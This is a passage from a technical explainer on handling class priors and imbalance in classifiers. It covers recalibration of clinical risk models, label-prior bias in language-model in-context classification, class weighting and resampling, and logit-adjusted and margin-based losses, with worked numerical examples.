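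The correction also cannot fix the slope. A slope of 0.69 means the model exaggerates the differences in risk between children, and it still overestimated the risk of those it gave a probability above 20%. The researchers found a benefit over treating everyone or no one only at thresholds between 7% and 22%. A clinic that kept a threshold of 50% after the correction would probably flag hardly any children.

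### Should a hospital recalibrate before it knows the cause?

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model as soon as it proves miscalibrated. They describe a hospital that tests another hospital's model for cancer recurrence and finds its probabilities wrong because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Recalibration makes the model fit the hospital testing it. But if that hospital's grading is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse almost everywhere else. If it is about to adopt the other hospital's grading, the original model will soon be better there too.

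The right correction depends on why a model misjudges risk. A model for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, underestimated risk among stroke patients at an academic hospital because its developers had used a community population with a lower underlying risk. A new intercept is a sensible correction in that case. A prostate cancer model misjudged risk partly because researchers and clinicians record family history differently. Clinicians tend to record it only when a relative's cancer was serious, so a recorded family history indicates more risk in clinical data than in research data. The coefficient for family history has to change, because a new intercept would only spread the error over all patients.

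Swaminathan and colleagues also criticise calls for recalibration at every site. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit. Many of these units have fewer than five beds and see too few patients to validate their own sepsis model. It is more useful to know that a model fails wherever doctors record family history in a certain way, because other hospitals can apply that knowledge without collecting new data.

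The argument is strongest for models that other hospitals will reuse. A hospital that has to advise patients this month may reasonably prefer probabilities that match its recent outcomes to ones it knows are wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked into the causes, and say even a partial understanding helps.

In the Kawasaki study, part of the difference in class frequencies came from the researchers' own oversampling, which they could undo without further investigation. They do not know why, apart from this, Fuzhou had four times the rate of aneurysms. Late diagnosis might explain some of it. The model already uses the time to diagnosis, so multiplying by an importance weight could count that delay twice, while an intercept fitted to actual outcomes would not. If the cause is local practice that will soon change, the new intercept will become outdated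 when it does.

### The class priors of language models

A large language model can classify text without training on the task. The user writes a prompt with a few labelled examples, adds a new case, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the label words. There is no training set from which to calculate the class priors, but the model still favours some labels over others. This preference acts as an implicit prior, which comes partly from pretraining on general text and partly from the prompt.

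Guo and Yuan (2026) measured how strong such preferences can be in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. They gave five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters the same sentiment examples with different pairs of label words. With eight examples in the prompt, Llama-3 chose "strong" over "weak" for 59% of the sentences, which is reasonable when half of them are positive. With "rich" and "poor", it chose "rich" for 99%. A model that almost always gives the same answer is right about half the time on a balanced test, so accuracy alone does not distinguish it from a model that is guessing.

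The model did not favour common label words more often than rare ones. In 14 collapsed cases, one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, and the model favoured the more frequent word in 7 of them. Its preference before it was given any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. The prompt could still reverse this preference. Llama-3 labelled 98% of sentences "ancient" rather than "modern" when positive and negative examples alternated, but labelled most of them "modern" when the same examples were in a different order.

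#### Contextual and batch calibration

Two popular corrections estimate the implicit prior and divide it out. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the case with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities. It then computes a score for each label:

score(label) = P(label | case) / P(label | "N/A")

Suppose a model gives a review a 70% probability of being positive, but gives the content-free input "N/A" an 80% probability. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives scores of 0.70/0.80 = 0.88 for positive and 0.30/0.20 = 1.50 for negative, so the prediction changes to negative. This is posterior correction with the content-free output as the old prior and equal class frequencies as the new one.

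Batch calibration uses the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled cases as the reference. In Guo and Yuan's tests, contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label words. Batch calibration rebalanced the two labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the predictions contained no information about the sentences after the shared preference for one label was removed.

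These results depend on the balanced test sets. Batch calibration treats any imbalance in the average prediction as bias, even if one class is more common in the batch. With two classes, subtracting the batch's mean log-odds is the recentring that Jhawar and Wang proved harmful under a pure prior shift. If 90% of a day's messages are harmless, the correction will make a previously unbiased model flag too many of them. Guo and Yuan regard the correction as a way to locate bias rather than a fix for deployed systems.

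Calibration may not help even when the data are balanced. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested language models on detecting anomalies in computer logs, using a benchmark in which half the incidents were anomalous. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently improved the balance of the predictions across different kinds of prompt.

Contextual calibration can also fail when labels are long. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long labels tend to get very small probabilities. Dividing by an equally small content-free probability can inflate their scores so much that the model chooses them for almost any case. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on eight datasets.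 The average F-score, which weights all classes equally, fell from 54.2 without correction to 15.4 with contextual calibration.

Their solution takes the nth root of the probability of a label with n tokens before dividing. This raised the average to 63.5, but it did worse than no correction on the two datasets with only four or five classes, where five examples in the prompt could already include every label.

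A single correction also fits poorly when the prompt changes from case to case, as it does in systems that look up the most similar labelled examples for each query. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, found that adding an example shifts the model's implicit prior towards that example's label, and shifts it more when the model had considered the label improbable. They trained a small network to predict the total shift from the sequence of examples. Correcting for the predicted shift raised accuracy over no correction by an average of 4.6 points for one model and 3.5 for a larger one, but training the network requires labelled data.

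#### Language models under prevalence shift

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested how well corrections work when class frequencies change. They studied language models that return probabilities for a user-supplied list of options, including a commercial model called Jev. They resampled five labelled datasets to simulate many different class frequencies, then measured the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy.

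For EM, the model's average prediction on unlabelled data from before the shift replaced the training prior. This implicit prior could be far from the true class frequencies. On sentences from financial news, Jev gave the neutral class an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral.

EM with the implicit prior reduced Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points on financial news and by 1.8 points on a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. It made no significant difference on the other three datasets, where Jev was already better calibrated. Using the true frequencies as the training prior left calibration worse than no correction on the two datasets where the implicit prior had helped. As in the screening example, EM would treat the model's usual shortage of neutral predictions as a real fall in neutral sentences and correct in the wrong direction.

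On the same two datasets, contextual calibration lowered the F-score of every language model tested by 8 to 27 points, and raised Jev's calibration error on financial news from 0.107 to 0.472. A plausible explanation is that "N/A" is itself neutral, so an accurate model gives it a high probability of being neutral. Dividing by that probability penalises the neutral class, which is the most common one in the financial data.

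Labelled data helped far more than any of the label-free corrections. On the hateful and offensive posts, EM alone reduced Jev's average calibration error under shift from 0.271 to 0.254, while bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of that improvement came from fixing errors Jev already made before the class frequencies changed.

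## Reweighting and resampling the training data by class

The corrections so far adjust the outputs of a trained model. A developer who knows the class frequencies in deployment in advance can build them into training instead. Training aims to minimize the average loss, where the loss measures how bad the prediction is for one example. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Common classes supply most of the examples, so they dominate the average.

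The average loss in deployment is a sum over classes:

deployment loss = sum of deployment prior × average loss on the class

Multiplying and dividing each term by the training prior gives:

deployment loss = sum of training prior × importance weight × average loss on the class

If the distribution of examples within each class is the same in training and deployment, the second line is the average training loss with each example's loss multiplied by its class's importance weight. Minimising it fits the model to the deployment class mix, even though every example comes from the training population.

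Like posterior correction, such weights lower recall for a class that is rarer in deployment than in training. A developer who wants to protect rare classes can instead aim at equal class frequencies, whatever the deployment mix. With k classes, the weight for each class is then 1/(k × its training prior). Every class contributes equally to the average, so training aims to minimise balanced error. According to *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), this weighting is the best way to do so when data are unlimited, under mild assumptions.

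Take 1,000 training examples, of which 900 are healthy and 100 ill.

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 900 | 100 |
| Weight for a balanced target | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Total weight | 500 | 500 |

Half of the total weight now rests on 100 people, which makes the average less precise. The effective sample size measures the loss:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

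Suppose a sample contains 100 ill and 900 healthy people, and a model's error rate is 20% in both classes. Its balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, then has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, the same as an ordinary error rate measured on 360 people. Adding healthy people could not raise this effective sample size above 400, but adding 100 ill people would raise it to about 655.

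In the blood test at 10% prevalence, these weights move the best cut from 2.10 to 1.00, as a ninefold penalty for missed illness did. A model flexible enough to learn the correct posterior would therefore give the same result as posterior correction. Weights are more useful when the model is too simple. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Because the line can't match the whole curve, the weights determine where it is wrong.

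### Copying, discarding and inventing examples

Resampling changes the set of training examples. Random oversampling copies rare examples until the classes are equally frequent, here with 900 examples each. On average, this is the same as giving each ill person nine times the weight of a healthy one, so the effective sample size is still 360, although the dataset now has 1,800 rows. Random undersampling discards 800 of the healthy people, leaving 200 examples in all. It never loses more than half of the effective sample size that weighting would keep. That loss may be tolerable if the rare class has thousands of examples, but not if it has thirty.

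According to the survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), undersampling makes the classifier depend more on which examples happen to remain, while oversampling can lead models without regularisation (a restraint on complexity), such as ordinary decision trees, to overfit. A theoretical analysis, *Restoring balance* (2024), found full undersampling inferior in every case it tested. Balanced accuracy was highest with a mixture of the two methods under severe imbalance, and with full oversampling under milder imbalance.

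SMOTE, the best-known alternative to copying, picks an example from the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then creates a new example at a random point on the line between them. Given two ill people with blood results of 2.0 and 3.0, it might create a third with 2.4.

*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) treats balancing as a label shift from the imbalanced training data to a balanced population. The error is then the sum of the error expected from training on truly balanced data and an additional error that depends on how far the added examples depart from the real rare class. For n rare examples with d features, the paper's upper bound for SMOTE contains a term of order (1/n)^(1/d), which the bound for plain copying lacks. With 100 rare examples, this term is 0.1 for two features and 0.63 for ten. Halving it with ten features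 would take 1,024 times as many rare examples. The bound therefore gives little reason to prefer SMOTE when there are many features, although an upper bound does not prove that SMOTE does worse on any particular dataset.

The benefits of balancing depend on the performance measure. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six kinds of model.

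| Measure | Share of 636 comparisons in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean, the square root of recall × (1 − FPR) | 83.5% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

Moving the blood test's cut from 2.10 to 1.00 raises G-mean from 67% to 84% without changing how the test ranks people. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on G-mean, by a median of about 0.04. Class weights did about as well as SMOTE. Weaker models may benefit more from SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues cite a benchmark on 104 datasets in which it raised the average AUC of decision trees from 0.81 to 0.88.

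The developer also has to set the test data aside before resampling. Otherwise copies of test cases, or points interpolated from them, end up in the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE make this mistake. In more than 20 studies predicting premature birth, near-perfect scores fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

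### Why large networks can ignore the weights

When the true boundary between classes is curved, a linear classifier has to trade some training errors against others, and class weights affect which errors it makes. A large neural network can often fit every training example, which leaves no such trade-off for the class weights to affect in the training data, even though the classes may still overlap among new cases.

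In a simplified version of the blood test, suppose that the highest result among healthy people in the training data is 2 and the lowest among ill people is 3. Any cut between them classifies everyone correctly. Let the logit for illness be slope × (x − cut), and consider only these two people, with nine times as much weight on the ill one. Once the margin of an example is large, its cross-entropy loss is about e^(−margin). Multiplying this by 9 has the same effect as subtracting log 9, or 2.2, from the margin. For a given slope, the lowest loss is then at:

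cut = 2.5 − 1.10 / slope

Training can keep reducing the loss by steepening the slope, which enlarges both margins. The best cut is 2.39 at a slope of 10 and 2.49 at a slope of 100. A handicap of 2.2 matters less as the margins grow, so the cut approaches the midpoint between the two people, whatever the weights.

With more features, the same process leads a linear classifier to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain why weights cannot move this boundary in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 9 is the same as including it nine times, and the copies all lie in the same place, so the distances that determine the boundary don't change.

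Byrd and Lipton had found the effect in realistic networks. They trained a network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights but different random starting points. (The first figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which would tend to raise it.)

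Mislabelling 5% of the images did not restore the effect of weighting, because the network memorised the wrong labels. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored part of it by limiting how far the margins could grow. Discarding examples of one class also changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse this. Undersampling can therefore work where weighting fails, because it removes some of the points that determine the decision boundary.

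Wang and colleagues replied that the loss function causes the problem. If the loss falls as 1/margin instead of exponentially, a weight no longer acts as a fixed handicap. In the two-person example, the best cut is then 2.25 at any steep slope, three times as far from the ill person as from the healthy one. They prove that under such a loss, the final boundary of a linear classifier depends on the weights. In one theoretical setting with severe imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least an eighth of balanced test cases, while the error with the new loss can fall to zero as the data grow. This requires a weight of about the cube of the class ratio, or 1,000 for a ratio of ten to one.

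They also tested the new loss on networks that had fitted all their training data. One task again used cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats in training and equal numbers in the test. The loss outperformed weighted cross-entropy on both image datasets, by as much as 9% in accuracy, though the gain was smaller and more variable for cats and dogs. Undersampling with ordinary cross-entropy was also competitive, and a rival loss did 2% better on cats and dogs after more extensive tuning. The results show that weights can work in large networks, but not that this loss is the best choice.

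### Common classes first, rare classes last

If weights make no difference at the end of training, any benefit has to come earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, with 100 images in each of two classes and 10 in each of the other two. They tracked its predictions on the training images after each step, or update of the network, which used a batch of up to 64 images.

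With ordinary cross-entropy, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and to separate common digits from rare ones by step 150. It did not distinguish the two rare digits from each other until step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, all four classes improved together, and the network distinguished them by step 70. Recall on rare digits in the test data also rose much earlier. Learning speed depended on the digits as well as their frequency, with 0 and 1 easier to learn as rare classes than 2 and 3. Weighting sped up learning of the rare classes in every combination tested.

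To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified network with a squared loss, in which training can adjust the internal representation of each example freely. The class labels then break down into three kinds of distinction, and the network learns each at its own speed. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the learning times are proportional to:

| Distinction | Ordinary training | At R = 10 | Square-root weights, at R = 10 |
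|---|---|---|---|
| Common from common | 1/√R | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare | 1/√((R + 1)/2) | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Rare from rare | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The delay between the first and last distinctions, divided by the time of the first, is √R − 1, which is 2.2 when R is 10 and 9 when R is 100. Square-root weights, which are inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, keep this relative delay below 0.42 for any R. When R is 10, they reduce it to 0.13.

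The theory predicts the order in which the network learns the distinctions better than the intervals between them. In the experiment the relative delay was 183/40 − 1, or about 3.6, instead of the predicted 2.2, and the network learned the second distinction close to when it learned the third, not the first as predicted. The analysis concerns fitting the training data, so it does not show how well the network will recognise new examples of a rare class. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave that question, and losses other than squared loss, to future work.

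### When to stop, and how strongly to weight

A developer who uses class weights with cross-entropy should normally stop training before the weights lose their effect. A sensible stopping point is where balanced error on held-out data is lowest. Wang and colleagues selected their models by weighted accuracy on held-out data and found that early stopping helped with both losses they tested. However, if the held-out data contain only a few examples from the rare classes, the lowest error may occur where it does by chance.

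Developers usually stop fine-tuning BERT, a language model, after three or four passes through the data. In Byrd and Lipton's test, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle under the most extreme weights. L2 regularisation is an alternative to early stopping, but the strength of the penalty then determines how much the class weights matter, and Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose that strength.

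Square-root weights are a reasonable starting point. In the simplified network, learning speed grows with the square root of class size, so a weight ratio of √R is enough to offset the difference in speed. Under the same equations, full inverse-frequency weights reverse the order, so the network separates rare classes from each other first and common classes last. The real network did not behave this way with full weights, which is another reason not to take the equations too literally. Other researchers had also found square-root weights robust in earlier experiments.

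Milder weights use the data more efficiently too. With 900 healthy and 100 ill people, square-root weights count each ill person three times as much as each healthy one and give an effective sample size of 800, compared with 360 for weights that fully balance the classes. But ill people then make up only 25% of the weighted data, not 50%, so the rare class is less protected.

Whether weighting should begin at the start of training is less clear. Intharah and colleagues describe two methods from image recognition, one that delays weighting until late in training and one that retrains only the final layer on balanced samples. The papers that introduced these methods report better results than balancing from the start. Perhaps using full weights from the start makes the network's features depend too heavily on the few images from rare classes. Developers can compare the schedules on their own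 held-out data.

### Wrong probabilities at the true prevalence

As in the Kawasaki study, a model trained on balanced data overestimates the probability of the rare class at the original prevalence. If 10% of people are ill, posterior correction lowers a predicted risk of 80% to 31%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* gives the example of a patient with an ovarian tumour, whose doctors could refer her for specialised surgery too readily if the model inflates her risk of cancer.

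Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured this effect on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They balanced the training data by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE and left the test data unchanged. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, while the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. For coronary artery disease, oversampling left the AUC at 0.76 but raised the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201. Predicting the average risk of 11% for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.099.

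Balancing the classes should raise the log-odds of the rare outcome by the logarithm of the original class ratio, according to Bayes' rule. The table compares this prediction with the overestimates in four of the models.

| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Predicted | No resampling | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 2.08 | −0.05 | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.05 |
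| Death from sepsis, gradient boosting | 7.4% | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, gradient boosting | 4.0% | 3.18 | 0.20 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | 3.03 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 3.16 | 0.36 |

The first two models shifted by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. In the intensive care model, undersampling produced the full predicted shift, but oversampling produced less than a third of it. This would be expected if a flexible model had fitted the training data so closely that the copied cases hardly mattered. SMOTE also produced much less than the predicted shift in the last two rows, perhaps because the synthetic patients differed from real ones in ways the model could detect.

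Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared the methods on five datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting. The average calibration error was 0.052 without balancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. Liu infers that the harm to calibration comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing the loss. But class weights may have done little harm because they barely changed the predicted classes, raising the F-score only from 0.530 to 0.533.

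On the most imbalanced dataset, with a ratio of 70 to 1, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the training set having only about 50 examples, because another sample of that size gave the same result. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the altered class frequencies. A model that had learned nothing from balanced data would give everyone a 50% risk, and its calibration error would be about 0.49.

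If the developer needs probabilities, Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and choosing a suitable threshold. For an accurate model of the 90/10 population, a threshold of 10% gives the same decisions as a threshold of 50% after balancing. Balancing is still worth trying when a network would otherwise learn the rare classes late or poorly. But class weights are the same for everyone in a class, so a gap between groups within a class may call for weights based on both group and class.

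A formula can undo the shift caused by balancing only if the model's predictions shifted by the amount the formula assumes. Liu found that the formula corrected predictions after undersampling but not after SMOTE, which also changes the distribution of features within the rare class. Fitting a correction to held-out data at the original class frequencies reduced SMOTE's calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021. The formula would also have failed for the oversampled intensive care model, whose log-odds were only 0.91 too high. It would have subtracted 3.03, turning a true 30% risk of death into a prediction of about 5%.

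## Logit adjustment and class-dependent margins

Class weights can lose their effect once a large network fits all its training examples. Logit adjustment instead offsets the logits according to the class priors, during or after training. Related methods require a larger margin for rare classes during training.

### Subtracting the log prior

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, derive the offset for a developer who wants the lowest balanced error. When every class counts equally, the best prediction is the class under which the observed features are most probable. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the posterior divided by the class prior. A network's logits estimate the log posteriors, apart from a constant that all classes share, so dividing by the prior becomes a subtraction:

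adjusted logit = logit − log (training prior)

The classifier then picks the class with the highest adjusted logit. This is posterior correction with equal class frequencies as the target. For any other target, the offset is the logarithm of the importance weight:

adjusted logit = logit + log (target prior / training prior)

Suppose a classifier distinguishes three diseases, A, B and C, which made up 90%, 9% and 1% of its training data. For one patient, it outputs logits of 4.0 for A, 2.5 for B and 1.0 for C.

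| Target mix (A, B, C) | A | B | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training: 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | A |
| Equal frequencies | 4.11 | 4.91 | 5.61 | C |
| A clinic's mix: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 3.30 | B |

The choice of target therefore determines which patients are diagnosed correctly. If the clinic has the third mix and the logits are accurate, then of 1,000 patients with these features, 349 have A, 390 have B and 261 have C. Predicting B gives the most correct diagnoses. Predicting C finds all 261 patients with C but misdiagnoses the other 739, while the unadjusted classifier finds only the patients with A. A clinic can estimate its class mix with the methods described earlier, but it still has to decide whether to adjust the logits to that mix or to equal frequencies.

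Menon and colleagues also let the developer multiply the log prior by a constant, τ (tau), tuned on held-out data, because large networks often give badly calibrated probabilities. Small changes in τ can change the prediction. In the example, it changes from A to B at τ = 0.65 and from B to C at τ = 0.68.

Another method, weight normalisation, divides a class's logit by a number instead of subtracting one. This fails when a rare class has a negative logit. If C's logit were −0.5, dividing it by the prior of 0.01 would give −50, whereas subtracting the log prior would give 4.1. The most popular version divides by the length of the class's weight vector in the last layer, assuming that common classes have longer vectors. Menon and colleagues found that the lengths followed class frequency under one standard optimiser (momentum) but not under another (Adam).

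### The same offset during training

A developer can also build the offset into the loss:

loss = −log ( exp(logit of correct class + log prior) / sum over all classes of exp(logit + log prior) )

The logit-adjusted loss adds the log class priors to the logits during training, whereas post-hoc adjustment subtracts them afterwards. These added offsets account for how common each class is, so the logits only have to represent the evidence. After training, the developer drops the offsets and predicts the class with the highest logit. Ren and colleagues introduced the same loss in 2020 under the name Balanced Softmax.

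The loss sets a different margin for each pair of classes, equal to log (rival's prior / correct class's prior). For a patient with C, the margin over A is log 90, or 4.5, so C's logit must be 4.5 higher than A's before the two count as equal in the loss. For a patient with A, the margin over C is −4.5, so the two count as equal when A's logit is 4.5 lower than C's.

Minimising this loss with unlimited data and a flexible enough model also minimises balanced error, a property called consistency. Menon and colleagues prove that a developer can combine offsets with class weights and keep this property. The developer chooses any positive number d for each class, weights that class's loss by d/prior, and uses log d as the offset. Setting d to the prior gives pure logit adjustment, and setting it to 1 gives inverse-frequency weights. Setting it to the square root of the prior gives the square-root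 weights of the previous section, with offsets half the size of those in pure logit adjustment.

### Margins that depend on class size

LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin), a loss that Cao and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives each class a margin proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples in that class. The exponent comes from an upper bound on each class's error rate on new cases. This bound is roughly proportional to 1/(margin × √n). When two classes are separable, widening one class's margin narrows the other's, and the average of their two bounds is lowest when each margin is proportional to n^(−1/4).

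In the previous section's example of 900 healthy and 100 ill people, the two people closest to the boundary are a healthy person with a blood result of 2 and an ill person with a result of 3. Without correction, the cut is at 2.50. LDAM's rule makes the ill person's margin 9^(1/4), or 1.73, times the healthy person's, which moves the cut to 2.37. A new ill patient with a result of 2.4 would then get the right diagnosis.

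Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, recommend the opposite. Their margins are proportional to n^(1/3), so the common class gets the larger margin and the cut moves to 2.68. The recommendations differ because LDAM's bound concerns balanced error, while theirs concerns ordinary error, to which the 900 healthy people contribute most.

IMMAX divides the difference between two logits by the margin of the correct class. The experiment used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, thinned out so that the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. The test set had the same imbalance. IMMAX classified 71.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 70.1% for ordinary cross-entropy and 70.4% for LDAM. A developer who cares about rare classes has little reason to use IMMAX's margins, since they favour the common ones.

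LDAM gives a class the same margin against every other class, common or rare, and Menon and colleagues show that the resulting loss is not consistent for balanced error, even with two classes. The argument for the exponent of −1/4 also assumes that the classes are separable, which they are not when some cases are ambiguous.

### Why additive offsets fade

Logit adjustment has a problem of its own in networks that fit all their training data. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove that additive offsets then stop affecting the boundary, just as class weights do, while multiplicative factors keep their effect. Their vector-scaling loss combines the two. With two classes and no class weights, it is:

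loss = log (1 + exp(offset − factor × margin))

Each class has its own offset and factor, and the rare class has the smaller factor. If that factor is a third of the common class's, the rare class's margin must be three times as large to reach the same loss.

In the example with two people, suppose the ill person has an offset of log 9 (about 2.2) and a factor of 1/3, and the healthy person has an offset of 0 and a factor of 1. The slope of the logit increases during training. The table gives the cut with the lowest loss at each slope.

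| Slope | Offset only | Factor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.62 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 2.34 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 2.49 | 2.26 | 2.24 |
| Limit | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The offset behaves much like the ninefold weight in the previous section, in that the cut returns to the midpoint as the slope steepens. But the factor scales the margin itself, so its effect remains. In the limit, the ill person is three times as far from the cut as the healthy one.

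Early in training, however, the factor harms the rare class. At a slope of 3, it puts the cut at 2.62, closer to the ill person than the uncorrected midpoint is. Kini and colleagues explain that this happens because, when all logits are still zero, multiplying a class's margin by 1/3 has the same effect on the next training step as giving the class a weight of 1/3. Adding the offset cancels this effect, as the last column shows.

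The theorem covers linear classifiers on separable two-class data. As the limit on the size of the classifier's weights rises, the boundary approaches the one whose class margins are inversely proportional to the classes' multiplicative factors, whatever the offsets and class weights. In a simulation with 100 examples, a tenth of them from the rare class, logit adjustment did no better than an ordinary maximum-margin classifier once there were enough features to separate the classes, while multiplicative factors gave a lower balanced error.

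Consistency assumes unlimited data, which no model can memorise if the classes overlap, whereas this theorem assumes a model that has fitted every training example and continues to train. A developer can see which assumption is closer to their own case by measuring recall on the training data for each class.

### How large should the offset be?

*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves that the logit-adjusted loss is consistent for balanced error only when τ = 1. With unlimited data, training with an offset of τ × log prior produces logits equal to the log-likelihood of the features plus (1 − τ) × log prior. The second term vanishes at τ = 1 but favours rare classes at τ = 1.3. In the example with three diseases, the classifier would then behave as if C made up 56% of patients and A only 15%.

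They also propose two new families of losses. The generalised logit-adjusted loss replaces the logarithm with a function that can be less sensitive to examples the model gets badly wrong, and enlarges the offset to keep the loss consistent. The generalised class-aware loss weights classes by inverse frequency and divides each class's logits by a factor, n^(1/3) by default.

Both families have bounds on how far balanced error can exceed its minimum when training has not quite minimised the loss. The first family's bound is proportional to 1/p, where p is the prior of the rarest class, and the second's to 1/√p. If the rarest class makes up 1% of the data, these factors are 100 and 10. This comparison overstates the second family's advantage, because its class weights also enlarge the loss that goes into the bound.

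The experiments used image datasets with an imbalance of 100 to 1. (The paper adds up the error rates of all classes. The table divides by the number of classes.)

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.5% | 53.5% |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 28.0% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| LDAM | 26.6% | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| Logit-adjusted, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.2% | 51.4% |
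| Generalised class-aware | 21.9% | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| Generalised logit-adjusted | 20.7% | 53.7% | 50.4% |

The better bound did not predict which loss performed better. It even applies to class-weighted cross-entropy, which did worse than no correction on all three datasets. The proof sets all the divisors to 1, but the experiments used unequal divisors.

The paper reports a slight advantage for the class-aware loss at 1,000 to 1, but those results are hard to interpret. Plain cross-entropy had a balanced error of 38% on CIFAR-100 at that ratio, far below the 62% at 100 to 1. The researchers thinned out the test sets in the same proportions as the training sets, and CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. The rarest classes probably had no test images left and so contributed no errors.

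In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an offset of exactly one log prior is best with limited data. Their loss is the logit-adjusted loss with τ renamed β. They trained networks on ten long-tailed image datasets, including six versions of CIFAR, with values of β from 1 upwards. On most of the datasets, a value above 1 gave the highest average recall.

Underfitting may explain why an offset based on the class counts was too small. After ordinary training on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network had lower recall for tail classes even on its training images. On new images, tail recall was nearly half its training value. On the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a network gave the tail classes on average 72% less probability than their share of the training data. The network therefore favoured common classes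 more than the class counts would justify.

These networks had not fitted all their training data, so the theorem of Kini and colleagues does not apply directly. Larger additive offsets still strongly affected test recall on Places-LT, a dataset with 365 scene categories.

| β | Head classes | Medium classes | Tail classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35.5% | 28.9% | 20.4% | 29.6% |
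| 1.3 | 34.9% | 29.9% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| 1.6 | 31.2% | 29.7% | 29.4% | 30.2% |

The researchers chose β = 1.3 because it gave the highest average recall. At β = 1.6, the average is only half a point lower, but the three groups have nearly equal recall. Compared with 1.3, tail classes gain 4.7 points and head classes lose 3.7, but the average falls because there are 131 head classes and only 71 tail classes. A developer who tunes β for average recall therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much inequality between classes to accept.

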